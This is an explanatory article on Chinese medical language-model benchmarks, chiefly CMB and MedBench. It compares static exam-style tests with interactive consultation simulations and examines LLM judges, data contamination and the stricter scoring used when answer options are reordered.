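# Chinese medical language model benchmarks: what MedBench and CMB measure, and what interactive evaluation adds

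## What a medical benchmark tests and what a consultation requires

CMB and MedBench are the best-known benchmarks for Chinese medical language models. A language model, such as ChatGPT or the Chinese system DeepSeek, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare many models on the same tasks.

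MedBench and CMB both began as collections of exam questions and written cases. This kind of test, usually called static question answering, gives the model all the information at once, and the model's reply cannot change what it receives next. Other researchers have proposed interactive evaluation, where the information the model receives depends on what it asks or does over several turns. Researchers disagree about how much either kind of test can support a claim of clinical readiness, meaning that a system can safely do a stated clinical task with real patients.

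### The steps of a consultation

A 30-year-old woman, for example, comes to an outpatient clinic after a week of fever and cough. Many illnesses fit this opening complaint, so the doctor has to take a history. *A clinical medicine level test at Jinan University School of Medicine* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines this as eliciting the relevant personal, psychosocial and symptom information from a patient. In practice, the doctor asks about things she has not volunteered and may not think worth mentioning, such as whether she has lost weight, whether anyone at home is ill, and whether she could be pregnant or allergic to penicillin.

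Next the doctor chooses examinations and tests, perhaps listening to the chest and then ordering a blood count and an X-ray. If the doctor expected ordinary pneumonia but the X-ray shows a cavity high in one lung, tuberculosis becomes more likely, so the doctor revises the diagnosis and probably asks about the family again. The doctor then decides about further tests, treatment, and whether she can safely go home, gives her an explanation she can follow, and arranges follow-up.

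The steps of a consultation repeat and overlap, and early mistakes can affect later decisions. For example, a doctor who fails to ask an important question may then make the wrong decision. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes physicians drawing out missing history, reconciling conflicting evidence and updating their hypotheses as new information arrives.

### Four formats and what each leaves to the model

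A multiple-choice test presents the woman's case as a vignette, a written summary that gives her history, examination and test results together. The model picks one of four or five possible diagnoses. An open-ended question uses the same vignette without the options, so the model has to write out a diagnosis and a plan and can't find the answer by elimination, but somebody has to grade what it wrote.

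A third format, supplied history, looks like a conversation but is still static question answering. The model receives a dialogue whose earlier turns, including the model's side, were written in advance, and it produces only the next reply. *CMB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this format for its written cases. Before each new question, the model receives the case description, the earlier questions and their reference answers. A model that got the diagnosis wrong therefore has the right one when it answers the question about treatment.

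In live dialogue, the model under test plays the doctor (the "doctor model"), and a second language model, the simulated patient, answers from a case file or script. The simulated patient reveals whether anyone else at home is ill only if the doctor model asks.

| Step | Multiple choice | Open-ended answer | Supplied history | Live dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening complaint | Given | Given | Given | Given by the simulated patient |
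| History-taking | Given | Given | Given, except perhaps the next question | Left to the model |
| Choice of examinations and tests | At most a pick from a list | Model can name tests, but no results come back | At most the next test | Left to the model, if the simulation returns results |
| Revision of the diagnosis | Rarely | Rarely | In part, along a path the authors chose | Left to the model |
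| Decision | A pick from a list | Left to the model | Left to the model | Left to the model |
| Explanation | Absent | Possible, to a reader who cannot reply | Possible, for one turn | Left to the model |
| Follow-up | At most a pick from a list | A written plan | A written plan | Only if the dialogue runs that far |

The last column shows the most a live dialogue can test, but how much a simulation covers depends on its design. One that stops once the model names a disease leaves out explanation and follow-up, as an exam question does. A text dialogue also can't test hands-on examination. The model can order an examination and read the finding, which is much easier than hearing a faint crackle through a stethoscope.

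### How medicine examines doctors

Medical educators faced this problem long before language models existed, and they test people both with written exams and by watching them work.

China legislated for its National Medical Licensing Examination in 1998 and first held it in 1999. The exam has a practical part and a written part, and candidates take the practical part first. In *Experiences, challenges, and prospects of National Medical Licensing Examination in China*, Wang (2022), writing from the centre that runs the exam, reports more than 13 million participants and more than 4 million licensed physicians. A notice from Anhui's provincial health commission, *关于做好安徽考区2025年医师资格考试有关事项的通知* (安徽省卫生健康委员会, 2025), gives the pass mark as 60 for the practical part and, for full physicians, 360 for the written part. Under the notice, candidates pay for the written part only after passing the practical.

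The written part has 600 multiple-choice questions, worth one mark each. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) describes four units of 150 questions. One covers basic medical knowledge, preventive medicine and health regulations, and the other three cover the body's systems and the specialties. A question may be a single sentence, a short case summary, part of a group on one case, or a matching exercise. The Anhui timetable allows two hours per unit, or 48 seconds a question, which is too little time to present a complicated patient.

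*Applying a video recording, video-based rating method in OSCEs* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the three stations in the practical part of the examination in Jiangsu province in 2020. Candidates spent 40 minutes answering clinical reasoning questions at a computer, 15 minutes examining a person who stood in for the patient, and 10 minutes performing a procedure such as suturing or resuscitation on a model. None of the stations was a patient interview. Wang concedes that communication and patient care are difficult to assess comprehensively with the examination, and that it does not test clinical reasoning enough. Wang proposes adding more stations and computer-based case simulations.

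An exam can test history-taking without a patient. The woman with the fever and cough comes from *临床医学专业技能考核题库*, the skills question bank of a vocational college in Yongzhou (永州职业技术学院). Students get 20 minutes to write down everything they would ask her. The marking sheet gives six marks for possible triggers, with 1.5 each for getting chilled, overtiredness, a recent respiratory infection and contact with other feverish patients. A student who has memorised the list does well, but the woman never answers, so the student never has to decide what to ask next based on what she said.

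The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Meng and colleagues date to 1975, is a circuit of short practical stations. Many stations use standardised patients, who are trained to play a patient in the same way for every candidate. Peking University's guide for its medical candidates (北京大学医学部, *客观结构化临床技能考核说明*, 2026) describes stations that closely resemble a consultation. At one ten-minute station, the candidate reads a few lines of history, names at least three possible diseases, questions the standardised patient and then reports a revised diagnosis. At the history-taking station, examiners watch for jargon, repeated questions and leading questions, and the standardised patient's rating makes up 20% of the mark. Stations where the candidate talks to someone playing a role account for 40 of the exam's 100 marks.

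Even this examination resets the case partway through. After questioning the patient, the Peking candidates move to a written station where they receive the complete history and examination findings, so a poor interview does not ruin their diagnosis. Giving a model the history has the same effect. The reset is fairer to candidates and helps examiners assess each skill separately, but it hides how an early omission would have affected the rest of the case.

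The national examination centre (国家医学考试中心) also has a computerised system for assessing clinical thinking in human candidates, described in *临床思维能力测评系统（CTA）介绍*. The candidate searches for questions to ask, the computer supplies the patient's answers, and the candidate then chooses physical examinations and receives the results. This is interactive evaluation in every sense relevant here.

Meng and colleagues studied 168 fourth-year students who took a national pre-internship test with six practical stations. After rescaling so that the average was 50, students scored 54.85 on emergency procedures and 54.56 on surgical procedures, but 45.43 on history-taking, the lowest of the four groups. The study covered only one school in one year, but it gives some reason not to assume that people who do well on other parts of a medical exam will also interview patients well. There is no obvious reason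 to make that assumption about a model either.

### The exam-based datasets

The exam-based datasets draw on the written part of the licensing examination because its questions exist as text with an answer key. MLEC-QA, from 2021, was an early one. Later papers describe it differently. In the CMB paper, Wang and colleagues say it has 21,700 questions from the pharmacists' examination, while *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) traces it to the medical licensing examination and lists it among datasets of more than 50,000 questions. CMExam is better documented. It started with 96,161 past physician-examination questions collected from the internet, and 68,119 remained after duplicates and questions that relied on an image or table were removed. Most of the questions in its test set fall under "medical fundamentals". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered 61.6% correctly,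 against 71.6% for the people whose answers came with the questions. CBLUE (2022) instead collects language-processing tasks, such as picking out the names of diseases in a medical text, though Ding and colleagues class it with CMExam as a static benchmark.

A model reported to have passed China's medical licensing examination has normally taken only the written half. Wang and colleagues describe models that score above 60% as past the threshold for a licence, but a human candidate must also pass the practical. The written half had the lower pass rate among medical students taking the examination for the first time in 2020. According to Wang and colleagues, 72.5% passed it, compared with 88.98% for the practical.

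### Why researchers use static tests anyway

There are good reasons to use static tests. Experts settle the answers to exam questions in advance, so scoring doesn't require clinicians, who are expensive. Exam questions also avoid the privacy problems of hospital records and the errors of online health forums, and they come with a pass mark that is meaningful outside computer science.

Tests with fixed questions are also repeatable. Wang, Qin and Wu gave the same 600 questions from the 2024 paper to two generations of models, eleven months apart. DeepSeek's score went from 92.0% to 91.0% and ChatGPT's from 87.2% to 89.3%, and neither change was statistically significant. Live examinations rarely allow such a clean comparison, even with human examiners. When Fu and colleagues had recordings of the procedures station rescored, the average rose from 12.49 to 13.55 marks. They suspect that an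 examiner on site had misunderstood the criteria for sterile technique and repeatedly deducted marks. A simulated patient that phrases its replies differently on each run adds similar noise to the scores.

Static benchmarks are vulnerable to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. CMExam collected its questions from the internet, and a company gathering training text could have done the same. But contamination does not fully explain the high scores. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a stated knowledge cutoff of July 2024, scored 94.7% on the exam that candidates sat in August 2025. Unless the cutoff is wrong or the 2025 exam reused many old questions, most of that score reflects real medical knowledge.

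Every question also carries the same weight. Of the 32 questions DeepSeek-V3.2 got wrong in 2025, two senior clinicians judged 15 to be high-risk errors, meaning they could directly affect a patient's safety or treatment. Each lost the model one mark, the same as a mistake about health regulations.

### Scoring free text, and checking the scorer

An answer key is not enough to grade a model that writes its answers instead of picking a letter. Graders usually score written answers against a rubric, a list of points written for a case or task. The Yongzhou marking sheet is one example. Because clinicians cannot read tens of thousands of answers, researchers often give the rubric to an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's free-text answers. They then need to show that the judge agrees with doctors, and two statistics are common for measuring that agreement.

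Rank correlation measures how closely two judges' rankings agree. It runs from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for opposite orders. If a doctor and an LLM judge rank five models the same except that first and second place are swapped, Spearman's coefficient is 0.9. The coefficient depends only on order, so an LLM judge that gave every model 20 points more than the doctor did would still reach 1.

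Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters agree on the same items, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It equals (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Suppose a doctor and an LLM judge each label 100 answers, and each calls 90 safe and 10 unsafe. If they agree on 90 of the 100, they agree on only five of the ten answers that the doctor called unsafe. Two raters labeling at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each rater had split the answers evenly between safe and unsafe, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

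The two clinicians who graded the errors for Wang, Qin and Wu agreed on clinical risk with a score of 0.925, which is about as high as agreement between human raters gets. A high rank correlation between an LLM judge and doctors may be enough for choosing between models, but it is poor evidence that the judge will detect a dangerous answer.

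## CMB: exam questions and textbook cases

Wang and colleagues released CMB, the Comprehensive Medical Benchmark in Chinese, in August 2023 and published it at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in June 2024. Its two parts are CMB-Exam, a set of multiple-choice questions, and CMB-Clin, a set of written cases with open-ended questions. The same group in Shenzhen builds the HuatuoGPT family of medical language models, one of which came first on CMB-Exam.

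CMB is not a translation of an English-language test, mainly because a translation would leave out traditional Chinese medicine. A traditional diagnosis names both a disease and a "pattern". For example, one patient with a common cold may have a wind-cold pattern and another a wind-heat pattern. *BianCang* (Wei, Peng et al., 2024), a paper about a model for traditional medicine, explains that patients with the same disease but different patterns may receive different treatments.

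### CMB-Exam

CMB-Exam has 280,839 questions. Many come from Medtiku, a Chinese question-bank website that gave permission to share them. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates, corrected scanning errors and deleted questions that Medtiku's users had marked as faulty. The questions cover the stages of a medical career, from undergraduate courses to exams for senior posts, and are divided into six categories and 28 subcategories. The test set takes 400 questions from each subcategory.

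| Category | All questions | Subcategories | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 124,926 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Nurse | 16,919 | 4 | 1,600 |
| Technician | 27,004 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Pharmacist | 33,354 | 8 | 3,200 |
| Undergraduate courses | 62,271 | 4 | 1,600 |
| Graduate entrance exams | 16,365 | 4 | 1,600 |
| Total | 280,839 | 28 | 11,200 |

Another 280 questions, with explanations by medical specialists, serve as worked examples. The remaining 269,359 form a training set.

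A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its six category scores, so the physician category makes up 44% of the collection but a sixth of the score. Political science, which is part of the graduate entrance exams, supplies 400 of the test questions and accounts for about 4% of the score.

One question describes an 11-year-old boy who has had a slight fever on and off for two months. His physical exam is normal, but an X-ray shows a round spot about 0.8 cm across in his right lung and enlarged lymph nodes. The model chooses among five diagnoses, and the right one is primary tuberculosis of the lung. This short vignette includes the X-ray findings, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to order an X-ray or interpret the image.

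Scoring is by exact match. A program extracts the chosen letter or letters from the model's reply and compares them with the key. Some questions have several right options, and a reply with only three out of four gets no credit. A correct reply also gets no credit if the program can't find a letter in it.

The CMB paper counts GPT-4 among the models that reached the 60% pass mark, but it scored 59.5% when it answered directly and 60.2% when it first saw three example questions with answers. These scores are averages across a mix of exams that no human candidate sits. GPT-4 scored 69.3% on the nurses' questions and 52.2% on the pharmacists', so an average near 60% is a poor guide to which exams it would have passed.

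Traditional medicine makes up a large part of the test. Six of the 28 subcategories cover only traditional medicine, including four of the eight for pharmacists, and the physicians' exams also include some. Wang and colleagues found that models did relatively badly on the pharmacists' subcategories that involve it. In *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the national pharmacists' exam of October 2023, and it scored 57.3% on the ordinary track but 38.8% on the traditional medicine track.

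The gap has since narrowed for some models. On MLEC-QA, the 2021 exam dataset, Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 82.6% in clinical medicine and 74.7% in traditional medicine, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored between 92% and 93% in both. On *LingLanMedBench* (2026), which covers only traditional medicine, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B averaged about 51 across its tasks and GPT-5 averaged in the high 40s, though GPT-5 was the most accurate at recognising prescriptions. American models' weakness in traditional medicine therefore seems to depend partly on the task.

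### The cases and what "multi-turn" means

For CMB-Clin, Wang and colleagues started with 108 cases from official medical textbooks. They dropped cases that depended on looking at a scan, repeated similar diseases, or lacked enough information to answer the questions. This left 74 cases with 208 questions. The last rule is sensible for an exam, but it excludes the situation at the start of most consultations, when the doctor doesn't yet have enough information.

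About 30% of the questions concern treatment, 18% the diagnosis and 14% the differential diagnosis, meaning the other diseases that could explain the findings. Another 13% ask which tests to recommend, and 12% ask the model to analyse a history that someone else has taken, which is a different skill from taking one.

The authors describe CMB-Clin as the first multi-round question-answering dataset based on real, complex medical records. They present each case as a dialogue between an examiner and a candidate. In slightly simplified notation, the input for the *k*-th question about a case is

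x<sub>k</sub> = D + Q<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>1</sub> + … + Q<sub>k−1</sub> + R<sub>k−1</sub> + Q<sub>k</sub>

where D is the full case description, each Q is a question and each R is the textbook's reference answer. The plus signs simply mean that one text follows another. The model's own answers appear nowhere in the formula, so this is supplied history, even though the input looks like a conversation. The model has nothing to find out, and it can even contradict itself between one question and the next without losing marks for it.

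This design, like the reset partway through Peking University's exam, keeps a wrong diagnosis from carrying over into the treatment questions. It also lets researchers see which kinds of question a model answers poorly.

### The short bowel case

The paper's example case is a 25-year-old man with severe diarrhoea. The model receives everything in the left-hand column below, then answers two questions, the first on the diagnosis and the second on the treatment.

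| What the model is handed | What a doctor would have had to do |
|---|---|
| More than ten large, watery stools a day since an operation | Hear the complaint, then ask how often, how much and since when |
| No blood or pus in the stool, no pain or bloating | Ask about each one |
| A car accident a year ago, after which surgeons removed about 40 cm of small intestine | Ask about earlier injuries and operations |
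| A blocked intestine a month ago, and emergency surgery to remove dead bowel | Ask why he had the recent operation |
| Where the surgeons cut: 60 cm below the start of the jejunum and about 25 cm before the large intestine | Get hold of the surgical record, since few patients would know this |
| About 4 kg of weight lost in a month, and poor sleep | Ask, and weigh him |
| Normal temperature and blood pressure, pulse of 96, soft abdomen without tenderness | Examine him |
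| Almost no white cells and no hidden blood in the stool | Order stool tests, partly to look for an infection |
| Haemoglobin of 102 g/L, slightly low sodium and potassium | Order blood tests |

The reference answer is short bowel syndrome in its acute phase. The man has too little small intestine left to absorb enough water and food. According to the reference, less than 100 cm remains. The model can work this out by adding the 60 cm and 25 cm given in the description.

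The hard part for a doctor probably comes earlier, in gathering the patient's history. Diarrhoea has many causes, and a doctor who never asked about the operations might well suspect an infection. One who did ask would still need the surgical record to learn how much bowel was left. CMB-Clin tests whether a model has the medical knowledge to recognise the syndrome when given these facts, but not whether the model would have asked for the record.

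The second question is even easier because the input now includes the diagnosis, "short bowel syndrome (acute phase)", and the reasoning behind it. The reference treatment is intravenous feeding with fluids and electrolytes, drugs to slow the gut, drugs to reduce stomach acid, and small amounts of liquid food once the diarrhoea is under control. A model that had just misdiagnosed an infection could still get full marks by recalling the standard treatment for short bowel syndrome. Experiments that present vignettes both whole and through dialogue measure how much models benefit from being given such information.

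The sample case that Wang and colleagues use on the dataset's public page shows a different problem with written descriptions. A 49-year-old man has pain and a lump in his lower right abdomen, and the reference diagnosis is a trapped hernia with a blocked intestine. The reference answer bases this partly on a swollen abdomen and vomiting, but the description mentions neither. In a clinic, the doctor would ask the man whether he had vomited. In CMB-Clin, a model can't give the whole reference answer if it sticks to the description, and would match it better by making up the vomiting.

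### How GPT-4 scored the cases

GPT-4 judged each model's answers using the description, the earlier questions and answers, the current question and the reference answer. It gave each answer a separate mark from 1 to 5 for fluency, relevance, completeness and medical proficiency. A model's CMB-Clin score is the average of the four.

Fluency therefore counts for a quarter of the score, though most general models got nearly full marks for it. BianQue-2, a Chinese medical model, scored 3.75 overall, with 4.86 for fluency and an average of 3.38 on the other three scales. The lowest possible score is 1, so 3.75 out of 5 is not the same as 75%.

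The lowest level of the proficiency scale describes an answer in plain language without medical terminology, even though doctors should often talk to patients that way. None of the four scales measures safety. A dangerous recommendation can lose marks as a factual mistake, but the judge is not instructed to treat it as worse than a harmless mistake.

To check GPT-4's scoring, Wang and colleagues asked three people with professional medical knowledge to score 320 answers from 11 models on the same scales. The experts' ranking of the models and GPT-4's had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. That is high, but the models' expert scores ranged widely, from 2.26 to 4.53, which makes them easier to rank.

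The experts and GPT-4 agreed less closely on individual answers. CMB reports four Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and all were above 0.71. At 0.71, one set of scores accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The experts also rated ChatGPT slightly above GPT-4, at 4.53 against 4.52, whereas GPT-4 as judge gave itself 4.67 and ChatGPT 4.53. The check supports using GPT-4 to separate strong models from weak ones, but it gives much less support to conclusions based on a gap of a tenth of a point.

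### Where the two halves disagreed in 2023

The results from 2023 are now a poor guide to what language models can do, but they are still useful for comparing the two kinds of test. The table gives a selection. The last column averages three further runs from January 2024, added to check that the case scores were stable. A number such as 34B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

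| Model | CMB-Exam (%) | CMB-Clin (1 to 5) | CMB-Clin, reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-II-34B | 76.8 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 74.4 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 69.2 | 4.67 | 4.79 |
| GPT-4 | 59.5 | 4.67 | 4.51 |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 48.9 | 4.43 | 4.28 |
| DISC-MedLLM, trained on CMB-Exam | 40.9 | 3.04 | 3.01 |
| DISC-MedLLM | 39.8 | 3.58 | 3.62 |
| ChatGPT | 38.3 | 4.53 | 4.51 |
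| BianQue-2 | 3.9 | 3.75 | 3.82 |

Model rankings on CMB's exam questions and textbook cases agree more than the exceptions suggest. The correlation is about 0.73 for the nine general-purpose models with scores on both. For the nine medical models, counting both versions of DISC-MedLLM, the correlation is only about 0.43.

HuatuoGPT-II-34B beat GPT-4 by 17 points on the exam but scored slightly lower on the cases, 4.60 against 4.67. Wang and colleagues conclude that their model still lags behind GPT-4 in dialogue about cases. The reruns do not support this, because GPT-4 fell to 4.51 while HuatuoGPT-II stayed at 4.60. A safer conclusion is that the two models roughly tied on the cases, despite HuatuoGPT-II's large lead on the exam. The comparison with Yi-34B, the model from which HuatuoGPT-II-34B was developed, is more consistent. After medical training, HuatuoGPT-II-34B scored well above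 Yi's chat version on the exam but below it on the cases in both sets of runs.

The CMB paper suggests that some Chinese developers may have specially strengthened their models for multiple-choice questions. This is plausible, since ChatGPT, for instance, scored ten points below Baichuan2-13B-Chat on the exam but slightly above it on the cases. But the two halves of the benchmark differ in content as well as format. CMB-Exam has many questions on traditional medicine, pharmacy and nursing, while the cases in CMB-Clin come from departments such as internal medicine, surgery and neurology, and none from traditional medicine. GPT-4 was weak in traditional medicine, so it would have done better on the cases even if both halves had used the same format.

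The judge, GPT-4, may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which would help OpenAI's models. This can't be the whole explanation, because the experts also put ChatGPT and GPT-4 at the top of the models they scored. But they did not score HuatuoGPT-II-34B, Yi-34B or Qwen-72B.

BianQue-2 almost certainly scored only 3.9% on the exam because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guessing on questions with five options and one right answer would score about 20%, so a model can only score this low by not giving a letter that the program recognises. BianQue-2 was trained to generate follow-up questions for patients, so it may have responded to some exam questions with requests for more information. Wei and colleagues, who also used exact matching, found that it scored less than 5% on all five parts of MLEC-QA. But the doctors who scored its case answers gave it 3.67,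 close to GPT-4's 3.75.

Results for two other models suggest the same thing. DoctorGLM scored 3.2% on CMB-Exam, but Wei and colleagues report scores between 28% and 34% for it on MLEC-QA. ChatGPT's score on CMB-Exam fell from 38.3% to 18.2% when it was told to reason before answering. Wang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning can mix correct information with irrelevant context. That may be part of the reason, but the score fell to around the level of guessing, so the program probably often failed to find the answer.

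The experiment with DISC-MedLLM, a model designed for medical conversations, is more informative because it compares the same model before and after further training. Wang and colleagues trained it on CMB-Exam's training questions. Its exam score rose by about one point, which is small enough to be chance on a test of 11,200 questions. Its case score fell from 3.58 to 3.04, and the drop was nearly the same in the reruns.

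After exam practice, completeness fell the most of the four scales, from 2.75 to 1.89, followed by relevance, from 3.24 to 2.52. Medical proficiency fell less, from 3.51 to 3.19. These drops suggest a narrower problem than the model getting worse at medicine. They are roughly what one would expect if it had learned from hundreds of thousands of exam questions to give very short answers. The CMB paper recommends adding other kinds of training data or rewriting the exam questions as dialogues. The cause may not matter much to someone choosing a model to talk to patients, since the exam score went up slightly while the answers got clearly worse.

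### Contamination

CMB's questions were on public websites, often with their answers, before CMB existed. Wang and colleagues at first withheld the answers to the test set. They published them on 8 January 2024 to make testing easier, and corrected some errors on 21 February. Any model trained on web text since then may have had both the questions and the answers in its training data.

The CMB paper raised the possibility of data leakage even for the models of 2023. Yi-6B-Chat, a small model, scored 65.9% on the exam and beat GPT-4. The paper called this result impressive but also a reminder of possible leakage. It offered no direct evidence, and a Chinese model could beat GPT-4 on these questions without leakage if it knew more traditional Chinese medicine.

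An exam newer than the model's training data is a better check. Chen and colleagues stopped collecting training data for HuatuoGPT-II on 7 October 2023 and tested it on the national pharmacists' exam held two weeks later. The 13B version averaged 52.3% across the exam's two tracks, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4. On CMB's pharmacist questions, the same two models had scored 64.9% and 52.2%. HuatuoGPT-II scored about 13 points lower on the new exam than on CMB, and GPT-4 scored about four points lower.

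This is consistent with HuatuoGPT-II having been trained on some of CMB's questions, or very similar ones, but doesn't prove it. CMB's pharmacist category includes several junior exams, and the new exam may have been harder in ways that lowered one model's score more than the other's. HuatuoGPT-II's remaining lead also came entirely from the traditional track. On the ordinary track, GPT-4 led by 57.3% to 52.9%.

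Training on CMB's own training set is legitimate, and the dataset's page offers it for "medical knowledge injection". But doing so changes what the test measures, because the training and test questions come from the same collection. Wei and colleagues included all 269,359 training questions when they built BianCang from the Qwen models. The gains on CMB were small, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct scoring 83.5% and its BianCang version 84.1%. On the clinical part of MLEC-QA, where they also trained on questions from the same source, the corresponding scores were 85.2% and 94.4%.

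The difference may arise because Qwen's training data already included much of CMB. But the researchers used the two sets of questions at different stages of training, and errors in CMB's answer key could also limit any model's score. Leaked answers can't explain all the recent high scores either, given how well DeepSeek-V3.2 did on the licensing exam of August 2025.

### Scores since 2023

The best exam score in the original paper was 76.8%. Wei and colleagues, in a paper revised in September 2025, report 86.4% for DeepSeek-R1, 84.1% for Qwen2.5-14B and 82.3% for DeepSeek-V3. Even the small Qwen2-7B-Instruct scores higher than every model from 2023. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind the best of late 2026, yet their scores are already within a few points of one another. CMB-Exam can still identify weak models but is no longer much use for choosing among strong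 ones.

Small score differences between papers mean even less, because each paper uses its own prompts and its own method of extracting answers. DISC-MedLLM scored 39.8% in the CMB paper and 32.5% when Chen and colleagues tested it. That gap is several times larger than the improvements that papers on new medical models report. For example, *SparseDoctor* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) raised the small model Qwen3-4B from 60.9% to 62.5%.

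Some of the comparison scores are wrong. Wei and colleagues list GPT-4o at 59.46% on CMB, a figure they took from the benchmark's leaderboard. That is GPT-4's score from 2023, and they list it alongside scores above 80% for GPT-4o on the clinical and public health parts of MLEC-QA. Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4 a score of 43.26%, which Chen and colleagues published as ChatGPT's score in a table that omitted GPT-4 because the benchmarks were too large to run on it. A reader who relied on these tables would think the new medical models had beaten OpenAI's best by 20 points or more.

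Developers still use CMB-Clin as well, and MedBench has adopted it as one of its tasks. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, gives scores out of 100 instead of using the original five-point scale. Baichuan's model scored 77.4, GPT-4o 75.4 and Claude 3.5 78.4. The three-point spread is too small to rank the models, because the test has only 208 questions and a language model judges the answers. The report counts CMB-Clin among its tests of real consultations, although the model receives the results of each consultation before it answers the first question.

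## MedBench from 2023 to 2024: two benchmarks with one name

Two Chinese medical benchmarks share the name MedBench. Cai, Wang and colleagues released the earlier *MedBench*, a fixed dataset of exam and case questions, in December 2023 and presented it at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2024. The later *MedBench* (2024), by Liu, Ding and colleagues, describes an online testing platform run by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The two papers share no authors, though three of Cai's co-authors also list the laboratory as an affiliation.

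Later papers use the name "MedBench" for either benchmark. *LLMEval-Med* (2025) uses it for the dataset and *MLB* (2026) for the platform. Scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable because the questions and scoring rules differ. MedBench v4 and v5 are later versions of the platform.

### The 2023 dataset

The dataset has 40,041 questions, most of them from exams that doctors in mainland China take at successive stages of their careers. The licensing exam supplies 27,248, the exam at the end of residency training 2,841, and the exam for promotion to attending physician 8,927. The other 1,025 questions, less than 3% of the total, are about clinical cases and cover examinations, diagnoses and treatments.

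Cai and colleagues' main findings were that Chinese medical models did poorly and that several general-purpose models showed considerable medical knowledge. The gap may partly reflect answer format, as it did for BianQue-2 on CMB-Exam, because developers had trained some of the medical models mainly for conversation.

### The 2024 platform

The platform holds 300,901 questions from 20 datasets, covering 43 clinical specialties. A developer downloads a set of questions, runs the model locally and uploads its answers. The platform then scores the answers and ranks the model. The reference answers stay on the platform's servers.

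Each test uses a sample of 8,913 questions, which Liu and colleagues replace every three months. They group the datasets into five dimensions:

| Dimension | Datasets | Example of a task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical language understanding | 6 | Pick out the diseases named in a text | F1 |
| Medical language generation | 2 | Turn a consultation transcript into a medical record | Word overlap |
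| Medical knowledge question answering | 6 | Answer an exam question or a question about medication | Accuracy or word overlap |
| Complex medical reasoning | 4 | Diagnose a patient from a written case | F1 or word overlap |
| Healthcare safety and ethics | 2 | Recognise when a patient should not take a drug | Accuracy |

F1 combines the share of the model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items that the model found. The overall score is the average of the five dimension scores, so the two safety datasets together count for a fifth of it.

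Eight of the datasets, CMB-Clin and seven from CBLUE, were already public. The team built the other 12 from exam papers, textbooks and real case histories. For three of these, a doctor with more than ten years' experience rewrote the cases so that models couldn't answer by recalling a published version, and two other senior doctors checked the result. The rewritten cases are vignettes that list the patient's symptoms, past treatment, medication, allergies and family history.

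*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), an audit of 53 medical benchmarks, found widespread contamination risks that the makers had done nothing to reduce, and little testing of robustness. The platform tries to address both problems. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its protection is incomplete, because nobody supervises how the uploaded answers are produced. A developer could have a doctor or a stronger model write them. Hiding the answers also does little to protect the public datasets, some of which had been online with their answers for years.

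### What "dynamic evaluation" means

Liu and colleagues' "dynamic evaluation" changes only the order of the answer options and the wording of the instructions, so it is still static question answering, not a conversation.

*MMBench* (2023), a test for models that process images, introduced this reordering partly because models may be biased toward a particular option, such as A, whatever the question. The test moves the options round one place at a time, so a question with five options appears five times. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly every time.

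This makes the test much stricter. If a model is right with probability *p* on each ordering, and its answers are independent, it earns credit on *p*<sup>k</sup> of the questions, where *k* is the number of orderings. With 80% accuracy and five orderings, that is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%.

| Accuracy on each ordering | Credit with five orderings | Credit with ten orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
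| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% (guessing among five options) | 0.03% | Almost none |

Independence is unrealistic, since a model that answers a question correctly in one ordering will usually do so in the others. A perfectly consistent model with 80% accuracy would also have a strict score of 80%. The strict score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. For example, ChatGPT scored 23.3 on safety and ethics. If every question had five orderings, its ordinary accuracy could have been anywhere from 23%, if it failed the other questions in every ordering, to 85%, if it failed each of them in only one.

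Liu and colleagues tested five models with and without reordering. ChatGPT here is GPT-3.5, ChatGLM3 is a general Chinese model, and the other three are Chinese medical models.

| Model | One ordering (%) | Right in every ordering (%) | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67.2 | 63.8 | 95% |
| PULSE | 48.8 | 20.2 | 41% |
| ChatGLM3 | 29.8 | 0 | None |
| BenTsao | 20.6 | 0 | None |
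| BianQue2 | 3.1 | 0 | None |

They conclude that ChatGPT is robust to reordering and that the other models rely on guessing to different extents. The result for ChatGPT is doubtful. The other four models' scores with reordering match the paper's detailed scores on its medical exam dataset, but ChatGPT's score is 63.8 with reordering and 18.7 in the detailed scores. If 18.7 is correct, ChatGPT lost most of its score too.

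The stricter rule may affect the scores more than the ranking. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compared the two scoring methods on spatial tasks and found that the models' rankings stayed broadly the same. On MedBench, the three weakest models all score zero under the stricter rule, which removes any difference between them.

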